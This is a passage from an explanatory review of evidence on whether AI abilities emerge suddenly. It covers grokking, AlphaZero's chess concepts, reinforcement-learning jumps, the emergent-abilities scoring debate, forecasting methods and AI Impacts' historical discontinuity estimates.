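The right-hand side gives the cosine of the sum using only the sines and cosines of the separate numbers, which a network can store. On a 12-hour clock, *x* would be nine-twelfths of a full turn and *y* five-twelfths. Their sum is one full turn and two-twelfths, which points to two o'clock.

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured how well the network answered when they kept only the rotations it would eventually use, and how much worse it did on its training examples when they removed those rotations. These measures changed smoothly and divided training into three phases:

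1. The network memorises the training examples.
2. The rotations gradually get stronger, while the score on new examples stays poor because the memorised answers still interfere.
3. Training removes the memorised answers, and the score on new examples jumps.

The researchers derived these measures from a network that had finished training, so nobody could have chosen them before the first jump. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, researchers typically obtain progress measures this way. Someone repeating the experiment could look for rotations from the start, but that would not help with a task whose solution nobody knows yet.

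Theory has done better at predicting what will happen. The same review describes work by Varma and colleagues (2023), who explained grokking as a competition between memorising and following a rule. The competition depends on weight decay, a common setting that keeps shrinking all the weights slightly. Memorising takes larger weights as the number of examples grows, while following a rule does not, so with enough examples weight decay eventually favours the rule. From this explanation, Varma's team predicted two effects that nobody had reported, and then observed both. A network that had already learned the rule went back to memorising when it then trained on far fewer examples, and a training set of intermediate size produced a late improvement that stopped short of perfect accuracy.

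Researchers can also create or remove the delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking with images, language and molecules, where it does not usually appear, and eliminated it on artificial problems like those Power's team used. They did this largely by controlling the size of the initial weights, which also affects the length of the plateau in Saxe's theory.

*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers found grokking in networks simpler than transformers, the type behind most language models, although some had suspected that it occurred only in transformers. Miller, O'Neill and Bui reported in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) that it also occurs in linear regression, which fits a straight line to data without a neural network, and that they could induce it by adding irrelevant information to the inputs. A long delay before a jump is therefore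 not a sign of a special capacity of large networks.

### When AlphaZero learned chess concepts

In chess, researchers can choose in advance what to look for, because players have been naming the important ideas for centuries. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined copies of AlphaZero's network from different stages of its training. For each copy, they tested whether they could use a simple formula to calculate concepts such as material balance or king safety from the network's internal activity.

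Many chess concepts became much easier to read off from AlphaZero's network within the first few tens of thousands of its roughly one million training steps. Piece values came to explain the network's judgement of positions early on, while subtler ideas such as king safety and mobility became important later. Its choice of opening moves also changed quickly, between roughly 25,000 and 60,000 steps. This period is about 3.5% of the run, so the change looks abrupt on a chart of the whole run, but AlphaZero still played a huge number of games during it.

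The order in which AlphaZero learned chess concepts resembles Saxe's pattern, in which networks first learn the distinctions that explain the most. Material decides more chess games than any subtle feature of a position. However, nobody derived AlphaZero's timings from the theory, so the similarity is only loose.

A list of human concepts would also miss any idea that AlphaZero found for itself. Even if a formula can recover a concept from the network's activity, the network may not use that concept to choose moves. Similarly, the X-ray network that held information about recorded race may not have used it to detect disease.

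### A sudden rise in reinforcement learning

A recent jump occurred in a much larger network. In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task and training makes the choices behind its more successful attempts more likely. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), by Sun, Cao and colleagues, applied this method to a version of Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, using puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, a computer game from 2010. The model had to write a short program that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, for example by accepting only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours. The researchers invented the notation for these programs, so the model could not have seen solutions before.

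Before training, the model solved none of the puzzles in this family in 128 attempts at each. If that covers all 100 test puzzles, the 12,800 failures put the average success rate below about 0.02%. The rate may still have been above zero, which matters because some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally.

The model learned nothing when it was rewarded only for complete solutions, because the training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle, and if they all fail there is no difference to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case that a program handled correctly. After this warm-up the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, but it had some successes to learn from when the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success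 rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

The model may also have been improving steadily during that plateau. Each training step used 768 attempts, 16 at each of 48 puzzles. A success rate of 0.1% would produce about one correct program every 1.3 steps, and a rate of 0.9% would produce about seven per step. Both rates look like zero on a chart that goes up to 100%, but the second gives the model about nine times as many correct programs to learn from. If more successes lead to faster learning, the curve will look much like Saxe's, in which progress depends on how much the network has already learned.

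Anyone could choose partial credit as a measure in advance, but it did not predict which puzzles the model would master. On a harder family of puzzles, the partial score also rose a little before levelling off, yet the model never solved one. Earlier practice also mattered. The model mastered the original family after practising pattern-matching puzzles, but its success rate stayed low after it practised number-comparison puzzles of similar difficulty.

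The researchers saw another jump when they trained the model to write simulations of bouncing balls. Its success rate on the training problems stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% at around step 200. The improvement carried over to some closely related problems but not others. The model solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had only seen separately, such as a moving box and gravity, but almost none that involved a new kind of motion, such as a ball that follows a perfectly repeating path.

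### Jumps on single problems and smooth averages

The *Manufactoria* jump was measured across a family of similar puzzles, so the curve does not show how the model improved on each one. Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, followed individual problems in CoNet, a simple model of reasoning with no neural network. CoNet is a web of 800 points with 40 links leading out of each. A problem is a starting point and a target. CoNet wanders along the links and solves the problem if it reaches the target within 20 steps. Training makes CoNet more likely to follow the links on successful routes.

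CoNet learned 128 problems at once, and its average success rate rose quickly at first and then slowly. But during the slow stage, individual problems went quickly from rarely solved to usually solved. Route lengths varied most at each jump, when new successful routes existed alongside failing ones. The plots cover only a selection of the problems CoNet learned late, so they don't show what share of all problems jumped.

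The average score can rise smoothly because different problems jump at different times. If 1,000 problems each go from 0% to 100% instantly, at times spread evenly over training, the average rises in a straight line. Saxe's theory also implies a smooth average for a network that is learning many distinctions of different strengths. Particular abilities can therefore change suddenly during a smooth rise in the overall score, and a network can make steady internal progress while its score is flat.

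It is less clear whether accuracy on single problems jumps like this in language models. Hu and colleagues also trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and its average score went through the same fast and slow stages as CoNet's. But in the individual curves they present, accuracy on a problem rises and then falls again. They think learning some problems interfered with others, but they could trace this interference directly only in CoNet.

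These experiments show ways a jump can happen, but they don't estimate how often jumps happen in large models. The researchers mostly chose tasks where they expected a plateau or had already seen one. Barak's team picked parity because it is a famously hard search problem, and Sun's team picked puzzles that their model always failed. Ordinary tests, by contrast, tend to hide jumps. If one family of problems makes up 1% of a benchmark, a jump from 0% to 100% on that family raises the total by one point, which is easy to mistake for noise. To estimate how often jumps happen, researchers would need to choose many abilities before knowing how each would develop, then track each one separately as a large model trains.

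## Scaling experiments: abilities that appear only in larger models

Most claims about sudden abilities in language models come from scaling experiments, in which researchers give the same test to finished models of different sizes or with different amounts of training. This is easier than tracking many abilities while one large model trains. Sometimes every small model scores at chance and the largest ones do far better. Researchers disagree about how much of this jump comes from the models and how much from how the test is scored.

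### Arithmetic at 13 billion weights

A language model trains by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. Researchers describe its scale by its number of weights or by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so training a model with 13 billion weights on 300 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations.

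*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "emergent ability" for an ability that smaller models lack and that extrapolating from them would not have predicted. One of its examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, in which each model saw two solved problems before attempting a new one. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several tenfold increases in compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the model with 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10²³ operations and 68 billion weights.

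Wei and colleagues collected many such thresholds from published results, including these:

| Ability | Models | Weights | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
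| Eight-digit addition, gain from writing out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row shows how much a threshold depends on the method. Extra training on worked steps began to help with eight-digit sums at 40 million weights, while GPT-3 needed 175 billion weights to do four-digit sums from a few examples. Wei and colleagues did not regard any of these scales as fixed and expected better training data to lower them.

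The Word in Context benchmark shows how a long run of failures can mislead. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on it, and GPT-3's developers suspected its basic design was the problem. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design because it was larger.

### How all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. An exact-match score counts a sum as wrong if a single digit is wrong, so it hides early progress, as Asirra's twelve-photograph test did.

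Their model of this starts from the loss, which for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right token. Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow. If it falls as a power of the number of weights, *N*, then the chance of getting all *K* tokens of an answer right is about

exp(−*K* × (*N*/*c*)^*α*),

where *c* is a positive constant and *α* is a negative one. Suppose each tenfold increase in weights halves the loss, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The chance of getting one digit right goes from 20% to 45%, 67% and 82%, and the chance of getting a five-digit answer right goes from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14% and 37%. On a test of 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, so its weak ability would look like none at all.

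Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped as models grew. When they instead scored the same outputs by how many tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, the scores improved smoothly. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than expected by chance.

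However, the arithmetic analysis used only the four models that OpenAI then offered, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion weights. It had no measurement near 13 billion, where Wei's GPT-3 curve began to rise. Four points can show that small models were already improving, but a smooth line through them could miss a steep change between the last two.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there used one of two scores: exact match, or whether the option the model gave the highest probability was correct. This is weaker evidence if those two scores are also common across BIG-Bench as a whole. They added that some jumps could be flukes, because there are so many combinations of test, score and model series. They put the number at about a million, although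 their figures of 220 tests, 40 scores and 10 series multiply to 88,000, which is still enough that many jumps could occur by chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used image networks for its most direct demonstration that the choice of measure can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. The researchers knew of no reported sudden abilities in such networks. They trained autoencoders, which compress a photograph through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as they widened the narrow layer. But when they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability to rebuild photographs abruptly. They produced the same effect in networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly.

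These experiments prove that scoring can create a jump in a network that improves smoothly, but not that it created every reported jump. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper makes a narrower claim, that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, though language models may have others that are real.

### Jumps that survive partial credit

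Wei and colleagues had already raised the scoring problem in 2022, but thought it was an incomplete explanation. Many of their examples were multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers that a single wrong token could make incorrect.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, provided stronger evidence. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Models with the same training loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. These were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

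For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This continuous measure also began to improve only below the threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain this case.

Du's team also explained why the Brier score, a continuous measure, can mislead. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that guesses at random with complete confidence averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that LaMDA's jumps on BIG-Bench disappeared under this score, but smooth Brier curves alone don't establish that LaMDA was steadily learning those tasks.

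Scores in Du's models rose gradually, though, once the loss fell below 2.2. The curve bends there but doesn't jump, so someone who kept testing new models would see scores start to improve well before the models did well on the exam.

### Skills that count only in combination

Scores can also jump because a test needs several skills at once. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis by Michaud and colleagues that text contains many small, separate skills, and that larger networks learn more of them. If a task needs six independent skills, and the chance of having each one rises steadily from 50% to 90%, the chance of having all six rises from under 2% to 53%. Giving partial credit for the final answer might not reveal this progress, but testing each skill separately would.

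This explanation can cover multiple-choice tests, unlike Schaeffer's account of long answers. But it is hard to test, because researchers rarely know which skills a task needs. MMLU is one of the clearer cases, since a model has to know the subject and give its answer in the required form. Learning the form could account for some of the jump, but probably not all of it. Du and colleagues point out that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. They suspect that MMLU is harder because RACE supplies a passage that contains the information.

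Another reply to Schaeffer is that the all-or-nothing score may be the one people care about. A bank, for example, needs every digit of a sum to be correct. Snell, Wallace and colleagues made this point about practical and policy decisions in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). It is compatible with everything Schaeffer's team found. Steady partial progress can help forecasters predict complete success, but only if they know how the two are related. Multiplying the probabilities of getting each token right assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false. A partial score can also rise a little and then stall without the model ever solving a problem, as happened with the robot-sorting puzzles.

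### Training runs that split into successes and failures

These experiments typically train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small transformers of each size to add long numbers. Each had a different random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

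At many model sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low cluster. The most common score jumped suddenly at a certain size, but the average rose much more smoothly. The share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs also grew mostly gradually.

Suppose, for example, that researchers train models of four sizes, that each run scores either 90% or 0%, and that the chance of success rises with size from 20% to 40%, 60% and 80%. The average score then rises evenly from 18% to 72%. But a researcher who trains only one model per size has a 20% chance of seeing the first success at the smallest size, 32% at the second, 29% at the third and 15% at the largest. There is also about a 4% chance that every run fails. Researchers who run this same experiment could therefore report different thresholds for the same ability.

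The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. So a smooth average can hide a real split between runs that learned the method and runs that didn't.

There was also a true minimum size. Single-layer models never managed the longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that, so anyone who relied on one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

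Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with a version of Qwen2.5 that has half a billion weights. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models did not give valid answers. With 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored at about the level of guessing or better. A model three times as large reliably reached that level with only 10%.

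Here the runs differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required form, and much less in what they knew. The loss on MMLU questions showed the same split, while the loss on general training text varied smoothly across runs. Overall training loss may therefore not show that a run will fail at a particular skill.

It is unclear how often this happens in the largest models, because the addition models were tiny and resetting two parts of a trained model is only a rough substitute for training it again from scratch. But a forecast for a single expensive training run should probably be a probability, at least for abilities near their threshold.

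### Predicting the jump from smaller models

Training loss is an obvious way to forecast when abilities will appear, since it falls predictably with scale. Once Du and colleagues knew that MMLU scores began to rise at a loss of 2.2, they could work out which other combinations of model size and training text would reach that loss. However, they found the threshold in models that had already crossed it, so they did not predict it in advance. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to their training text, tokenizer and model design.

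Snell and colleagues tried to find the threshold using only models that had not reached it. They relied on fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model begins to improve on the task at a higher loss than an ordinary one, and more examples move this point further. They described the loss *E* at which improvement begins as

*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^*a* + *C*,

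where *D* is the number of examples and *k*, *a* and *C* are constants that they fitted to the data. To predict what an ordinary model would do, they followed this curve back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

They fitted the curve to saved copies of a model with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the stronger copies to see how early the method would have worked:

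| Test | Compute needed to reach the threshold, relative to the models used for the prediction |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

The larger models already existed, so the predictions were tested against known results. The GSM8K figure is also a little too favorable, because a prediction from slightly stronger models narrowly missed the 0.1 limit.

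Snell and colleagues made one real forecast. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, the largest of which has 70 billion weights, solved almost none of the programming problems in a test called APPS. The method predicted that a LLaMA 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion weights, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion. No LLaMA 2 model of that size exists to check the forecast against. The forecast also shows that an error of 0.1 in loss is larger than it sounds, since a difference of about 0.15 would separate the 70-billion model from one more than four times its size.

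Performance can be predicted much further ahead on tasks where models have already started to improve. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance on such tasks from models with a thousandth of the compute. Small models are also useful for choosing between training datasets. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), the DataDecide experiments used continuous scores to make results on several tests over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the final compute. But ranking datasets is easier than predicting when a model will first succeed at a task.

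Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analyzed 77 existing public models. They reduced each model's results on eight standard tests to three numbers, which captured about 97% of the variation between models. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from those numbers to the score on a harder task. The curves were smooth for four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei's team had called emergent. Such a curve can easily look like a jump in an experiment with five models spread over a huge range of sizes.

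Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones, usually with 47 models in the first group and 30 in the second. They judged the predictions accurate, and much better than those based on compute alone. They also published their curves in May 2024, before testing them on newer models. By September they had checked them against 20 of these and reported that the curves held up. One of the 20 was Llama 3.1 405B, which has about 58 times as many weights as Llama 2 7B, the usual cutoff for the weaker group. This is the best evidence here that researchers can predict an "emergent" score before seeing it.

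However, the forecast used the new model's results on the standard tests to predict its result on another task, so it could not predict how good the next model would be overall. Fitting the curves also required some models that were already slightly better than chance. For the arithmetic tasks, Ruan's team lowered the compute limit to a quarter of the usual level, because too many of the weaker models could already do the sums almost perfectly.

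van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to learn something from models that score zero. They made each problem easier by adding hints, for example by showing part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints got stronger, even in models that failed without them. Apart from limits at the top and bottom, they described accuracy as

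1 / (1 + e^(−(*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃))),

where *C* is the logarithm of training compute, *H* is the strength of the hint and the *β*s are constants. More help and more compute enter the formula in the same way, so a small model with a strong hint gives information about a large model without one. To make a forecast, they put in the compute of the large model and set *H* to zero.

Van Adrichem and colleagues ran their most detailed test on Delphi, a series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. Without hints, the models scored near zero on GSM8K until training reached about 10²² operations. Using hints and only the models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, the researchers predicted the largest model's score, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several series of models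 and three tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, using hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

The Delphi prediction spanned a thousandfold gap in compute, compared with fourfold for Snell's team, and it gave a score as well as the point where the ability begins to appear. But the researchers again tested their prediction against withheld results from models that already existed. They also used a stronger model with access to the solution, and blended its next-token predictions with those of the model under test. Forecasters could avoid using the stronger model by showing the tested model partial solutions, but they would still need a correct solution to every problem.

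The main comparison also left out cases in which every model in a series scored zero, so it could not show whether the method predicts abilities that never appear. Van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three training runs at each smaller scale but had only one at 10²³ operations, so they could not tell how much that run's score depended on the random seed.

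## Long records of progress: how fast the human range was crossed

A scaling experiment usually compares models from about the same time. A record of the best scores on a task over decades also reflects faster computers, new methods and bigger budgets. AI Impacts has used such records to estimate how long programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people. Its estimates range from three years to almost fifty.

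### From beginner to champion

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996 (already near expert level) | 2016 | 20 |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The chess estimate starts with a program that played at an Elo rating of about 800, typical for a beginner. That rating comes from a diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find his source. The estimate ends with Rybka 1.2, which was rated 2902 on the Swedish list in 2006, when the highest human rating was Garry Kasparov's 2851. Programs gained about 2,100 points over this period, an average of 43 a year. Ending the estimate with Deep Blue's win in 1997 would still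 give a span of 40 years.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* covers the period from 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television, to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew because he had cancer, and Chinook took the title without beating him, so 1994 is the year a program came close to the best player.

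Early Go programs rarely played in rated tournaments, so Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relied on informed guesses that they were better than human beginners by 1987. Her end date depends on comparing two versions of AlphaGo. The first beat Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017, but the match was too short to show which was stronger. By October, a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. The new version was therefore probably better than Ke if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against him. It almost certainly would have, because a program with an 11% chance of winning each game would have had only about a 0.1% chance of winning all three. The argument also assumes that strength carries over from one opponent to another. That assumption failed badly for KataGo but is reasonable here.

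The StarCraft dates are weaker. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) starts in 1998, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, and ends with AlphaStar's win over MaNa, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. He calls this a high professional level in the text but superhuman in the table. The start date is also for the original game, while AlphaStar played its sequel. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) mostly agreed with the critics who attributed that win to inhumanly fast control. With limited controls, AlphaStar later ranked in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players on the game's ladder, or about the top 135, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. The 20 years therefore measure how long it took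 to reach that group, and AlphaStar may not have been the best player in it.

### The choice of beginner and expert

The ImageNet estimate of three years depends heavily on a few people. To get a score for beginners, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) had five people, some of them friends of the researchers, take the test without a time limit. Their top-5 accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. For the top of the human range, it used the 94.9% scored by A1, the better of the two annotators trained for the 2014 study.

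Choosing a different one of the five as the beginner changes the result:

| Beginner | Top-5 accuracy | Year the best program passed it | Years until 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the five | 74% | 2011 | 4 |
| Median | 81% | 2012 | 3 |
| Strongest of the five | 89% | 2014 | 1 |

The choice of expert matters more. Networks overtook the best of the five labellers from the 2020 study only in 2022, although that study scored the answers differently. If 2022 is the end date, the crossing took 8 to 11 years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* used no beginners. It set the lower line at roughly twice A1's error rate and the upper line at half of it. By that measure, the crossing took four years, from 2013 to 2017. The same project estimated that programs for limit poker, where the rules fix bet sizes, took 18 years to go from better than average to unbeatable.

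ImageNet beginners also started with much more of the relevant skill than chess beginners. An adult who has never seen the list of categories can already recognise thousands of objects, and mainly has to learn the list and some unfamiliar animals. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess still has almost everything to learn. The first complete chess program seems to have played at beginner level from the start, and its successors took another 49 years to reach the top of the human range. Image classifiers took at least 14 years, counting from an early network of 1998, to reach the level of an untrained person, and three more to match A1. Most of the work in vision came before classifiers reached the human range, so comparing only the time spent within that range makes progress in vision look far faster than in chess.

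Retinopathy has no beginner in its record at all. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, starts with a program from 1996 that was already just below expert level, and compares later programs with an average over 14 ophthalmologists:

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists, average | 82% | 95% |
| Program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
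| Program, 2007 | 86% | 77% |
| Program, 2013 | 97% | 59% |
| Program, early 2016 | 94% | 72% |
| Google's network, late 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

Johnson says crossing the human range took about ten years, but 1996 to 2016 is twenty years. The table is poor evidence for the jump it seems to show after two decades without progress, because the researchers used different photographs and reference diagnoses, and some tests may have been much harder than others.

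The best results are also weak evidence of how well a typical product performs. Retinal Physician describes a test of seven retinopathy programs on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. The programs' sensitivities ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders.

### How to measure a jump in years

A crossing can be slow overall and still include a sudden leap. To look for leaps, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measured how far each new record was ahead of the earlier trend. Its formula for the size of a discontinuity amounts to

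(new record − previous record) / past yearly rate − years since the previous record.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the past rate, and large if it equals at least 100. It also judges whether a record is "robust", meaning a clear break with a well-established trend. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a trend needs at least two earlier points, and the past rate is the average rate between two of them. The researchers choose which two, and whether to assume linear or exponential growth.

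AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, is the best-known candidate for a sudden leap in machine vision. The winning top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. It fell by 2.4 points in the first year and 9.4 points in the second, which is 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate. Since the second drop took one year, the discontinuity was 2.9 years.

A straight line is a questionable choice, since it is usually much easier to go from 50% to 49% than to halve an error of 2%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm of the error and with its reciprocal:

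| Scale | Progress, 2010 to 2011 | Progress, 2011 to 2012 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 years |
| Logarithm of the error (base 2) | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years |
| 1 / error | 0.0033 | 0.0222 | 6 years |

All three figures are below ten years, so AlexNet does not count as a discontinuity. But the earlier trend consists of only one step, from 28.2% to 25.8%. If the 2011 winner had done one percentage point worse, the discontinuity would be about 6 years on the first scale and 12 on the third, and AI Impacts would have reported a moderate discontinuity. With a result one point better, the first figure would fall to 1.5 years. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". The data are enough to rule out an enormous leap, but not to distinguish a modest one from ordinary variation between contests.

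The results after 2012 suggest that AlexNet was the start of a faster trend rather than a single leap. Relative to the previous year, the winning error fell by 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012, 29% in 2013 and 43% in 2014. If AlexNet had been a single leap, progress should have returned to its old pace. Instead it stayed at roughly the new pace for at least two more years, while most teams switched to the same kind of network. The best 2012 entry from any other team had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so the older methods seem to have stalled.

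A forecaster extending the old trend in 2011 would have missed this change. That method gives an error of 23.4% for 2012 and 18.6% for 2014, but the 2014 winner had an error of 6.7%. The ten-year cutoff was made for trends in ships and buildings that go back centuries. In a field where the error can fall by more than a third in a year, being four years ahead of the trend may matter a great deal.

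### Chess, telegraphs and other technologies

The evidence on chess is much stronger, because the Swedish ratings give a 34-year trend. Their largest jump, equal to four years' worth of progress, came in 2008 and is below the ten-year cutoff. According to AI Impacts, it happened when the association introduced faster computers at about the same time as a new program, Rybka 3. Two other rating lists, whose hardware did not change, also show large jumps around then, so better software must account for part of the rise. However, the Swedish ratings cover only the later part of the human range, and there are no comparable ratings for the first 27 years of the crossing.

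Chess and image recognition were two of 21 areas in which AI Impacts looked for discontinuities. It examined 38 trends in all, and the others included bridge spans, explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic:

| Finding | Trends, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| At least one discontinuity of 10 years or more | 20 (53%) |
| At least one of 100 years or more | 15 (39%) |
| At least one of 100 years or more that was also robust | 12 (32%) |

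These percentages come from technologies chosen because they might have advanced abruptly, so they don't represent technology in general. The researchers collected about 90 suggestions, studied some for which they could find data, and describe their results as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are. Even in this selected group, only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities. People had also proposed the two AI cases as likely jumps, but neither reached ten years. Two cases are too few to show that AI progresses more smoothly than other technologies.

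Some of the historical jumps resemble the illusion in the twelve-photograph test. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, put the speed record for carrying a military payload across the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but none of that progress affected the record until one could cross the ocean. The change was predictable from the growing range of aeroplanes, but not from the speeds of the fastest ships.

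Other jumps began a period of faster progress, as AlexNet did. The highest temperature at which a material could conduct electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new family of materials appeared in the late 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that. In these cases, whether the faster rate will last matters more to a forecaster than the size of the first jump.

### AlphaGo after adjusting for hardware, data and staff

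In its list of promising research projects, AI Impacts described Go programs as a particularly important case to check for a discontinuity, provided that the comparison adjusted for hardware. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes this request. But none of the group's 21 finished case studies covers Go, so there is no agreed figure for how many years of progress AlphaGo represented.

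The day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Miles Brundage published *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, in which he made a rough adjustment for hardware. He accepted that the program was a great achievement but thought its win over Fan Hui looked more sudden than it was. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on many combinations of processors, from 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor up to 1,920 and 280. With the same methods throughout, its Elo rating rose from about 2200 to well above 3000, which is the difference between amateur and professional strength. Under the Elo formula, a player with an 800-point lead has an expected score of 99%.

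Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier Go programs, used no graphics processors and slightly fewer ordinary processors than the smallest version of AlphaGo. That version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and its main rival, Zen. Most of the visible gap between AlphaGo and earlier programs therefore came from comparing programs running on a small computer with one running on a very large computer.

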